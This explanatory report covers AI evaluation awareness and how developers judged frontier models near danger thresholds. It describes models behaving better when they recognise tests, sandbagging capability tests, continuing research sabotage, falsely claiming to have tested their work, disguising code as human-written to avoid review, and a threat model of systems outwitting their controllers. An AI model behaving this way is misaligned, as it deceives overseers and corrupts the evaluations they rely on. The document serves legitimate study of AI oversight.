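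Comparisons between models can go wrong at lower levels of awareness. Suppose one model misbehaves in 1 per cent of tests and recognises 20 per cent of them as tests, while a newer one misbehaves in 0.8 per cent and recognises half. Under the formula, the newer model's true rate is 1.6 per cent, compared with 1.25 per cent for the older one, even though its test results look better.

The same calculation applies to capability tests if a model fails on purpose. A checkpoint that could fix 80 per cent of software faults would score 64 per cent, below the developer's cut score of 75, if it recognised a fifth of the tasks as tests and deliberately failed them.

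### Experiments that change a model's awareness

OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of some behavioural tests. Some of the evidence comes from a September 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. During one experimental training run, the share of cases in which the model said it was being evaluated rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. If the model recognised only these tests and behaved well in all of them, its rate of misbehaviour in the tests it did not recognise would have gone from 1.02 times the rate across all tests to 1.26 times.

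The researchers also edited the models' written reasoning to add or remove thoughts about being tested. Models took covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user, less often when their reasoning mentioned a test than when it didn't. This is good evidence that stated awareness can affect behaviour, but editing the text can't remove awareness that a model never writes down.

Stated awareness of being tested increased in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini after training designed to reduce scheming, and also after ordinary training to improve their abilities. If covert actions become rarer after anti-scheming training, some of the decrease may therefore come from the model recognising tests more often.

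Anthropic tried to suppress Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested by altering its internal activations. Researchers made four directions associated with testing by subtracting activations between paired prompts, much as Nguyen and colleagues had done for their probes. In one pair, one prompt described an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and the other described an AI having a conversation. The researchers also made control directions from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. While the model worked, they pushed its activations opposite to a testing direction at every layer.

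An earlier experiment gives some reason to think this method can work. Researchers trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) in tests but not in real use, so they knew how its behaviour depended on its awareness of being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, pushing the model's activations towards "deployment" made it add fewer hints in tests.

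Anthropic ran automated audits of Opus 4.6 in which another model played the user and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Suppressing one of the four directions made Opus 4.6 mention tests less and misbehave moderately more. Its rate of misaligned behaviour rose above Opus 4.5's normal rate but stayed below Sonnet 4.5's. The increase was largest for cooperating with harmful requests from users and harmful instructions from developers, and smaller for unprompted deception and attempts to gain power. Suppressing the other three directions had much smaller effects.

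Suppression changed little on most other tests. The rate of bad behaviour stayed near zero in scenarios that gave the model a chance to sabotage research, commit blackmail or frame someone for a crime. Scores on two sets of practical biology questions didn't change significantly either, so Anthropic found no sign that the model was hiding its knowledge of biology.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, says that suppression results of this kind are what one would expect if awareness were restraining bad behaviour, though questions about causation remain. One, which Anthropic itself raises, is whether the model spots misuse partly by checking if a request is a test. A request for help with an absurdly blatant fraud may make the model suspect an evaluation, but the same suspicion could also make it refuse a real criminal. If so, suppressing the suspicion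 would make the model behave worse in tests than it would in real use.

The suppression was also incomplete, and Anthropic couldn't strengthen it much further without making the model's output abnormal. In the blackmail scenario, suppression nearly eliminated mentions of testing, but the model's activations still showed fairly high rates of unspoken awareness. The model may therefore have almost never blackmailed only because it still recognised that the scenario was contrived.

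Awareness doesn't always improve behaviour. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) strengthened or weakened awareness in several models and found that the effect on safety-related behaviour varied in both size and direction. An evaluator therefore can't correct a result just by multiplying it by 1/(1 − a).

### What the latest system cards report

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 stated some situational awareness in about 6 per cent of audit transcripts, mostly in the most extreme scenarios. An average rate is most misleading when awareness is concentrated in this way. Anthropic judged that awareness had so far affected behaviour only modestly.

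The same system card compares three kinds of audit with real coding sessions. Both the model's own ratings and probes of its activations could distinguish fully invented scenarios from real use. When Anthropic built the scenarios from real sessions, the probes couldn't distinguish them from real use, but the model's ratings still could to some extent. When it ran invented scenarios in a real coding environment, the ratings failed instead. An estimate of *a* therefore applies only to one kind of test, and evaluators should be wary of one that comes from a single method.

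AISI used new methods to make its tests of Claude Opus 5 more realistic. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8 per cent of runs in one evaluation and 2.8 per cent in another, but it picked the test out of a pair 95 per cent of the time. AISI warned that it couldn't be confident that good results reflected the model's behaviour in real use.

Some of AISI's conclusions are nevertheless fairly secure. In one evaluation, AISI started models partway through a task in which they had already begun to compromise safety research. Claude Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 runs (0.1 per cent), compared with 13.6 per cent for Claude Mythos 5 and 0.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. Even if awareness had made the Opus 5 figure ten times too low, Opus 5 would still have continued far less often than Mythos 5. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is less secure, because it depends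 on the two models recognising the tests about equally often.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led to a similar dispute in September 2026. In one test, OpenAI set a difficult hacking task and hid a second answer in the surrounding software, which it was against the rules to take. Astra never tried to take it, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried most of the time. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the scenario was contrived and that in at least half of the runs Astra reasoned about how it would be graded.

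Those runs alone can't explain the result. If Astra had behaved like Sol in the other half, it would have broken the rules in more than a quarter of all runs. Either Astra is better behaved in this situation, or it recognised the test in nearly all the other runs without mentioning it. The second possibility is hard to rule out because OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Apollo Research also tested Astra and concluded, according to the AI news site Transformer, that low rates of misbehaviour did not "provide substantial evidence" either way.

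### Stricter and looser standards

Treating any recognition of a test as disqualifying would exclude too much as a general rule, even though recognition gives a model an opportunity to game the test. Heidari and colleagues found that even base models have internal signals that separate tests from ordinary conversations. If every current model counts as aware, evaluators can't use the label to decide which results to trust. Recognition also doesn't make a model better at every task. For example, a model that recognises a mathematics question as a benchmark item doesn't become any better at mathematics. The strict standard does make sense when even very rare misbehaviour would be disastrous, since the tolerable value of a is then close to zero.

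Recognition is harmless in the formula if s is zero, so others might argue that only changed behaviour matters. But evaluators can't easily measure s, because they would need to know how the model behaves when it is sure nobody is testing it. Suppression experiments give only a rough estimate, and monitoring real use may miss rare or well-hidden behaviour. If a is small, however, s hardly matters. For a model that recognises 5 per cent of tests, the factor is at most about 1.05 under the other assumptions, whatever the value of s.

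The reason for a change in behaviour also matters. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes incidental dependence on test cues, caused by a lack of robustness, from strategic dependence, in which a model uses the cues to pursue different objectives in different settings. If a model refuses more often just because a prompt looks like a benchmark question, rewriting the prompt may solve the problem, but a model that uses cues strategically to behave well during tests could switch to whatever cues remain.

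Evaluators could reasonably assume that s is 1 unless they have good evidence that it is lower. They would then treat a model as too aware for a test if the resulting factor could change the decision.

### What to write instead of "is situationally aware"

An evaluator can state the measurements and the conclusion they support. For the developer testing for deception, a report might read:

"The model deceived a user in 6 of 3,000 simulated office tasks (0.2 per cent). It mentioned testing in 2 per cent of runs. When asked afterwards, it identified 45 per cent of the tasks as tests, and the share was about the same for the most tempting tasks. If it answered honestly and behaved well in every test it recognised, the true rate of deception would be about 0.4 per cent, with an upper limit of about 0.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The results support the claim that it deceives users in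 fewer than 1 per cent of similar real tasks, but not the claim that it does so in fewer than 0.5 per cent."

If the model had identified 95 per cent of the tasks as tests, the upper limit would be almost 9 per cent. The evaluator should then report that the test can't show whether the true rate is below 1 per cent. Apollo Research did something similar with Claude Opus 4.6. It found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo gave no formal assessment. Apollo said its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

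## How have developers judged models close to a danger threshold?

Apollo Research could decline to assess Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic still had to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Several AI companies have policies that tie such decisions to capability thresholds, the levels at which a company has to take stronger precautions. Anthropic's policy is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Both companies have judged models close to a threshold and published some of their reasoning.

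### Precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025 it had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed ASL-3, which it had not applied to any earlier model. ASL-3 includes tighter security against theft of the model and filters that block help with dangerous weapons.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the current wording of the threshold for these safeguards, which covers chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The policy doesn't specify how much help is significant or what probability counts as "serious potential". "Basic" is a little clearer, because the policy gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as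 an example. Two people who agreed about everything a model could do might still disagree about whether it had reached this threshold.

Opus 4 did much better than Anthropic's previous model on tests related to such weapons, and several outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic said only that it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, and it applied ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action". Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, stayed at ASL-2.

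This decision depended on where the policy placed the burden of proof. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If tests left a one in five chance that Opus 4 was over a threshold, a company with this rule would add extra safeguards, but one that waited for proof of danger would release the model without them.

The first version of the policy, from 2023, relied on tests chosen in advance and a sixfold safety margin. Anthropic dropped the fixed tests because the most accurate ones changed too often, and the fixed margin because nobody could say with confidence how large it should be. This made the policy more adaptable but left more to the judgement of the people assessing each model.

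When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, it wrote that it had been able to introduce ASL-3 on its own and at a reasonable cost, but that this might not be true of the safeguards for more capable models. More expensive safeguards are harder for a company to apply whenever it is unsure whether a model needs them.

### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic also had a threshold for AI research, AI R&D-4, which a model reached if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. This definition refers to a real job but doesn't specify how often the model may fail, how much supervision it may have, or which researcher's work counts. Anthropic explained that doing most of a junior researcher's short tasks would not be enough, because the job also requires competent work over long periods.

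By February 2026, Anthropic's tests could no longer settle whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, because the model had roughly reached the levels below which Anthropic would have ruled this out. Yet it failed a test for a lower threshold, solving an average of 21.24 out of 45 difficult tasks from SWE-bench Verified when Anthropic required more than 22.5. Flaws that OpenAI found in that benchmark may partly explain the failure.

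Anthropic therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether there was a more than 50 per cent chance that three months of improvements in scaffolding and tools would turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

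Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five, and each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could become such a replacement within three months.

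It made sense to check surprising answers, but Anthropic doesn't describe a similar check on the eleven who had said no. Without one, Anthropic would have missed any misunderstandings among those eleven, and the follow-up could only have moved the result toward "no".

The question was also worded so that someone who thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the model could become a replacement should have answered no. All 16 respondents answered no, but each may still have seen a substantial chance that Opus 4.6 would reach the threshold. The sample was small, too. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random, up to about 17 per cent of their colleagues might have answered yes, at 95 per cent confidence.

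The staff's comments are more informative than the vote. Some said that Opus 4.6 could finish a week of junior work in less than a day if a person guided it. But they also said that it lacked taste, was slow to change its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large bodies of code. Staff estimated that it made them 30 to 700 per cent more productive, with a median of 100 per cent. By these accounts, the model does much of the job but still needs a supervisor, which makes it a borderline case of automating the work "fully".

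Anthropic had set no cut score for this survey, but it expected a model over the threshold to get many positive answers from most or all parts of the company. It did have a rule for an earlier survey about Claude Opus 4.5. According to Ryan Greenblatt, the first author of the study of password-locked models, Opus 4.5 would count as below the threshold if a majority of staff thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and a majority thought it made them less than three times as productive. Greenblatt objected that if even a quarter of staff thought the model could do the job, this would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could.

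Under the majority rule, a model would be judged below the threshold even if seven of 16 people surveyed said it could already replace a researcher. Those seven might be mistaken, as Anthropic decided its five were, or they might be the people who had learned to use the model best or whose work suited it best. A majority vote can't distinguish these explanations, so evaluators need to find out why people disagree before they discount the minority.

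Greenblatt still thought Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold, but he said he would have been much less sure from the system card alone. He said he relied partly on METR's time horizons and on an assumption that the model was not a big leap from its predecessors. He recommended testing models on tasks that take a person a week or two. He also wanted Anthropic to publish the exact survey questions, lower the cut score, and make sure respondents had used the model for more than a week or two.

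Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said the model was in a "gray zone" where the margin was unclear. If the model had crossed the threshold, the policy would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks from a model that pursued harmful goals of its own. Anthropic prepared a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, because after Opus 4.5 it had promised one for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance with the policy wouldn't depend on such a subjective judgement.

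### The zone of ambiguity

When it announced version 3.0 of the policy later that month, Anthropic admitted that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In several cases, a model had clearly approached a threshold, but it was unclear whether the model had crossed it. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as an example. Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't a strong argument that the risk was high either.

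Anthropic could deal with its own uncertainty by adding safeguards. But it had also hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. A statement that it could not rule out a danger was too weak to persuade them.

A test of Opus 4.6 shows how much a judgment about a model's biology capabilities could depend on the cut score. PhD-level biologists used the model to plan difficult laboratory work, and graders counted the critical failures in each plan, out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important sign of growing capability. For Opus 4.6, it lowered that figure to 1.8 after consulting experts, because it thought the new figure better reflected the obstacles people face when they turn a written plan into physical work.

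Plans made with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which put the model on the safe side of both the old and new cut scores. The change in cut score increased its margin from 2.1 failures to 4.8. Plans made with Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 failures, only 1.1 from the old cut. Anthropic's reason for the change may be good, but a standard that moves as models approach it gives outsiders less reassurance. The two models' results were also hard to compare, because participants had three days with Opus 4.6 and four with Opus 4.5.

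Written plans can't show whether people would succeed in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in a randomised trial of 153 novices, who attempted laboratory tasks that stand in for stages of work with viruses. One group could use language models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with 6.6 per cent of the other group.

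These figures mean that about four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With so few successes, the trial could also have missed a large effect. The researchers would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of the separate tasks and estimated that access to a language model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

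People can cite the main outcome as evidence that the models gave novices no real help, or the 1.4-fold estimate as evidence that they did, and the interval is compatible with both views. A larger trial would narrow the interval, but even an exact figure of 1.4 wouldn't settle whether a model can "significantly help" people, because the policy doesn't specify how much help is significant. Small gains can also compound. If a project had five independent stages and a model made success at each one 1.4 times as likely, completing all five would be more than five times as likely.

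The trial is also out of date. Anthropic complained that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The participants were novices, so the results don't show how much a model could help a team of experts.

### The reworded threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic now has separate thresholds for known weapons (CB-1) and new ones (CB-2). In June 2026 it assessed Claude Mythos 5, which it gave only to trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5, the public version of the same model with extra safeguards. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it found it difficult to say so with full confidence. By then, it would have needed compelling evidence to place a model below CB-1.

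CB-2 was harder to judge, and Anthropic had reworded it only two weeks earlier. Under version 3.3 of the policy, a model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for rare human experts, whose scarcity Anthropic regards as the "primary barrier" to developing new weapons. Anthropic explains that the model must enable a well-resourced team to do all the work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists. The weapons must be able to cause harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

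Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that the old wording had covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors in general. The new threshold is harder to reach, so he thought the change weakened the policy. He pointed out that a shortage of top specialists is only one of many barriers, and thought that a well-funded state might succeed with second-tier specialists. He also doubted that a model would have to help with the whole process to be dangerous.

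Anthropic says in the policy's list of changes that the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". That aim is reasonable, because the old wording could apply to any model that saved experts a lot of time, including models that left the hardest part of the work undone. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether scarce expertise is the primary barrier. If it is, the new wording identifies the models that matter most. But if most of the difficulty comes from several lesser barriers combined, a model could remove enough of them to be dangerous without replacing any world-leading specialist.

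Mowshowitz also complained that a system card had called the change a clarification, although the policy itself called it a revision. He wanted Anthropic to say openly if a model ever met the old standard but not the new one.

Mythos 5 may have been such a model. Anthropic judged that it didn't reach CB-2, but wrote that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is close to how Mowshowitz described the old wording, so the new wording probably affected the verdict. But the old threshold may have included other conditions that Mythos 5 didn't meet.

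Anthropic placed Mythos 5 near the CB-2 threshold. Its strongest evidence that the model might have crossed the threshold came from an exercise in protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models, and all six pairs had access to Mythos 5. Two of the three pairs without a specialist produced better plans than all three pairs with one. The pairs finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

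The exercise suggests that specialists had little advantage once everyone could use the model, but six pairs is a very small sample. If the pairs had finished in random order, non-specialists would have taken the top two places one time in five. Anthropic also had no pairs work without the model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would otherwise have been.

Experts who tested Mythos 5 found that it rarely had ideas they considered new. It also went along with flawed plans, even when it had noticed the flaws. In another exercise, five teams used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic gave these weaknesses more weight than the model's strong test scores, partly because AI models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests. But the company acknowledged that the model might already be able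 to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

The word "functionally" leaves room for this kind of judgement. It isn't clear whether a model functionally substitutes for a specialist if it can replace them in three areas out of ten, or for most of a project but not all of it. Anthropic judged Fable 5 below the threshold, but responded to its doubts by adding filters that restrict access to advanced biological research.

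### A doubled rate of progress

Anthropic also replaced its threshold for AI research. Under version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, models reach the new threshold if they could "fully substitute" for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also reach it if the rate of AI progress doubles, probably because of automated research.

Progress in AI multiplies from year to year, so doubling its rate here means achieving two years' growth in one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year as the year before, and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the effective scale of their models grows ninefold a year. At double that rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year, which is nine times nine.

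Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double a company's rate of progress. The median respondent in the Opus 4.6 survey thought the model had made them twice as productive, but this wouldn't have been enough to reach the new threshold.

Anthropic compares progress with both the rate it would have expected and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must seem likely to accelerate further if the trend continues. Version 3.4 added that AI progress must actually be speeding up. Suppose growth would have slowed from a factor of nine a year to a factor of three without AI tools, but the tools kept it at nine. They would have doubled the rate of progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, since two years of threefold growth also give a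 factor of nine. Anthropic would still say its models hadn't reached the threshold, because progress hadn't sped up.

Although the threshold is numerical, applying it requires a judgement about causes. In April 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview had improved more than the earlier trend predicted. It attributed the extra gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research and concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, though with less confidence than for any previous model. An outsider could check whether the scores were above the trend, but could not check the explanation without inside knowledge of how Anthropic had trained the model.

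In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was above the historical trend by about the same amount as Mythos Preview, and took this as evidence against an acceleration that builds on itself. It also judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. Its examples included cases where the model claimed to have tested its work from start to finish when it hadn't, and tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. METR's testing was consistent with Anthropic's conclusion.

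The two examples show faults in honesty and care more than a lack of technical skill. They are good reasons not to let Mythos 5 work alone, but better training could remove such faults without making the model better at research. A verdict based on them may therefore have a smaller safety margin than one based on a lack of ability.

### OpenAI's verdict on Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026 about Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. The Preparedness Framework has a threshold for cyber capabilities called High and a more serious one called Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, describes two ways to reach Critical. One is to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks without human intervention. The other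 is to devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal". A hardened system is one its owners have specially protected against attack.

OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems are "many", how well protected a hardened system must be, or how different an attack has to be from earlier ones to count as novel. But "all severity levels" and "without human intervention" are strict if taken literally.

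After a few days of testing, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI acted before establishing that the model had crossed the threshold.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the threshold. Part of the new evidence came from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks from known flaws. Astra scored 100 per cent, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. It therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less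 text.

Using recent flaws makes contamination less likely, though 20 flaws in one program are a narrow sample. During the same test, Astra found and used two flaws that V8's developers didn't know about. This is stronger evidence against contamination, because the model can't have memorised reports that nobody had written.

Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In each, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. These results are the most relevant to the threshold, which is about unknown flaws. OpenAI tested Astra with fewer restrictions than the public version has, so the verdict applies to the model's capability rather than to what an ordinary user could do with it.

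The published evidence doesn't show that Astra can do this in "many" hardened systems. OpenAI describes successful attacks on one browser and one operating system, but doesn't say how many systems it tried or how many Astra failed on. It also doesn't explain how much the experts helped. The threshold requires a model to work without human intervention, but OpenAI makes a weaker claim in its summary of the verdict, that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step".

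The verdict is still reasonable. Browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended kinds of software, so a model that can break into both can probably break into others. Missing a real capability could give attackers a powerful tool, which is worse than the delay to some legitimate work that a false alarm would cause. It therefore makes sense to interpret "many" loosely when deciding whether to add safeguards. The same evidence would be too weak to support a claim about how often Astra succeeds against hardened systems in general.

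### Burden of proof, decision-makers and outside checks

In nearly all these cases, the company took precautions without establishing that the model had reached the threshold:

| Model and threshold | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons (May 2025) | Could not rule it out | Applied ASL-3 safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AI research (February 2026) | Not reached, but in a "gray zone" | Prepared a report on the risk of sabotage |
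| Claude Mythos 5, CB-1 (June 2026) | Treated as reached | Kept ASL-3 safeguards on the public version |
| Claude Mythos 5, CB-2 (June 2026) | Not reached, but near the border | Added filters for advanced biology to the public version |
| Astra, Critical (7 August 2026) | Could not rule it out | Paused work that lacked stricter security |
| Astra, Critical (1 September 2026) | Reached | Limited access to advanced cyber capabilities |

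The burden of proof differed between cases. With Opus 4, Anthropic's uncertainty was enough to trigger the full safeguards. Under the same rule, Mythos 5 would probably have counted as over the CB-2 threshold, since it was "near the border". But Anthropic's current policy requires it to discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, so it can use its best judgement even when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI, by contrast, moved from a precautionary verdict to a positive one with Astra. A positive verdict is more useful for persuading other companies and governments, which Anthropic had found harder to do because of its own uncertainty.

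Company insiders made all the decisions. For Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, one group at Anthropic tested the model and a separate team criticised the group's report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decided. When Anthropic assesses a model between its regular risk reports, as it did with Mythos 5, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. In its two announcements, OpenAI didn't name the people who decided.

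Outsiders did some of the testing. A US government centre tested Opus 4.6 on biology for a week, and METR tested Mythos 5's ability to do AI research. OpenAI promised in August to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations on testing Astra, but its September announcement cites no results from them to support the verdict.

Independent tests are particularly useful when a company depends on a model to help assess itself. Anthropic disclosed that its staff, short of time, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that tested the model and to analyse the results. The company didn't think this had created a significant risk, but it warned that a model with harmful goals could use such work to influence its own evaluation.

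Anthropic has also committed to independent reviews of its risk reports by people with no financial interest in the company. But a review is required only if the published report omits important information and covers a model that Anthropic itself judges to have reached the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic wrongly judged a model to be below that threshold, no outside review would be required. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help govern the company, has been able to request a review regardless of Anthropic's judgement.

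## Where is a sharp threshold defensible?

Many of the disputes about Opus 4.6, Mythos 5 and Astra concerned the meaning of words such as "significantly", "fully" and "many". A developer could avoid some of these disputes by using a sharp threshold, such as success in 20 per cent of attempts at a simulated attack, but would then have to defend that number. The number would be easier to defend if models changed abruptly near the threshold, or if their gradual improvement had abrupt effects there. Even if neither is true, the developer has to start taking precautions at some point and may do better to choose it in advance.

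### A break in the model

A sharp threshold is easiest to justify when the success rate jumps. Suppose one checkpoint solves 10 per cent of the repair tasks, the next solves 90 per cent, and no checkpoint scores in between. Moving the cut score between those figures doesn't change the result for any checkpoint, so the choice between 70 and 80 per cent doesn't matter. In the series of 1,000 evenly improving checkpoints, by contrast, moving the cut score from 70 to 80 per cent changes the result for 100 of them.

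A developer who claims to have found such a break should show that it persists with closely spaced checkpoints, partial credit, repeated training runs and better elicitation. Signs of a change inside the network at the same point would strengthen the claim. Studies of emergence rarely provide all this evidence, and the clearest jumps they report come from small networks. The break also has to bring performance to a useful level, which a jump from zero to 30 per cent doesn't do for a customer who needs 95 per cent.

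Developers sometimes build sharp limits into a model. For example, a model that accepts at most 8,000 tokens of input can't read a 50,000-token report all at once. But such a limit may not matter much in practice, because a scaffold can feed the model the report in pieces.

### A break in the consequences

Gradual improvement can still have abrupt effects. Suppose a task has 100 independent steps and fails if any step is wrong. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes the task 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9 per cent per step, it completes the task 90 per cent of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for exact-match scores, but here the all-or-nothing standard comes from the task, not from an evaluator's choice of metric.

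Whether the change is sudden depends on how quickly errors become rarer. The table shows what happens as the error rate keeps halving:

| Errors per step | Success on the 100-step task |
|---|---|
| 4% | 2% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 0.25% | 78% |
| 0.125% | 88% |

If each halving took six months, someone who tested the model once a year would see it complete the task 2, then 37, then 78 per cent of the time. On a task with 1,000 steps, the same rise would begin a little over three halvings later and take just as long.

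People who expect little warning of dangerous AI often argue, similarly, that what matters is whether a system can outwit the people trying to control it, and that a steady rise in skill could quickly turn occasional success into reliable success. Taking control might also require several abilities at once, such as hacking, persuasion and AI research. If a plan needs five independent abilities, and a system succeeds 95 per cent of the time at four of them but only 5 per cent of the time at the fifth, the plan would work about 4 per cent of the time. Improving the fifth ability to 95 per cent would raise the plan's success rate to 77 per cent.

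Such a change can also be slow, as in chess. Under the standard rating formula, a player should score about 10 per cent against an opponent rated 380 points higher and about 90 per cent against one rated 380 points lower. A chess program that gained 50 points a year would need about 15 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent against an opponent whose rating stayed the same.

Critics of the argument reply that real tasks leave more room for error, because a model can try again, people can help it, and partial results can be useful. Retries make the change come earlier but don't necessarily make it more gradual. Suppose the model notices every failed step and may attempt each step up to three times. With 90 per cent reliability per attempt, it gets through each step 99.9 per cent of the time and completes the 100-step task 90 per cent of the time. Its success rate on the whole task rises from 10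 to 90 per cent while its reliability per attempt rises from 72 to 90 per cent. That rise takes about one and a half halvings of the error rate per attempt, compared with more than four without retries.

Human help makes the change more gradual. Someone who checks the work and corrects mistakes can let a model take one step between checks if it gets 90 per cent of steps right, ten if it gets 99 per cent right, and a hundred if it gets 99.9 per cent right. In each case, the model completes these steps without a mistake about 90 per cent of the time. As models improve, the person has less and less to do, but the model doesn't suddenly become useful.

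Partial results are more useful in some tasks than in others. An intruder who never takes over a whole network may still steal files from it, but a weapon with one faulty part may not work at all.

The argument for sudden danger is therefore strongest when the model has no help and an unfinished task achieves nothing. Both conditions may hold for a system that acts secretly against its operators, and a single failed attempt might also expose it. But ordinary customers would already be using the same model with supervision, so evaluators could track its reliability on individual steps before it could complete the whole plan.

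Even a steep rise in success rate doesn't identify a single point of acquisition. Without retries, success on the 100-step task goes from 10 to 90 per cent as reliability per step rises from 97.7 to 99.9 per cent. A developer can use that range to decide when to have safeguards ready, but would need another reason to choose a point within it.

### A line drawn for a decision

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to add safeguards to a model. Let p be the probability that the model has a dangerous capability. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which means adding safeguards that the model didn't need, and M the cost of a miss, which means leaving out safeguards that it did need. Adding the safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and leaving them out has an expected cost of p × M. The developer should add them when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is equivalent to

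p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability that the model has the capability exceeds 1/20, or 5 per cent. The threshold rises to 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally bad.

Anthropic and OpenAI followed roughly this reasoning when they took precautions with Opus 4 and Astra because they could not rule out a danger. By contrast, a company that acts only when a dangerous capability is more likely than not treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad.

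False alarms can do harm beyond the burden of the safeguards. Gekker and colleagues warn that if an overly strict evaluation leads to unnecessary restrictions, people may no longer trust it when a real danger appears. A miss also does less damage if the safeguards would have prevented only part of the harm. In the example, a miss might mean a net loss of 19, because the safeguards would have prevented a harm of 20 and imposed a burden of 1. If they could prevent only half that harm, the net loss would be 9, and the line would rise from 5 to 10 per cent.

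The rule is less useful when a miss would be catastrophic. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever the probability is above about one in a million. No practical test could bring the probability that low, so nearly every model would need the safeguards.

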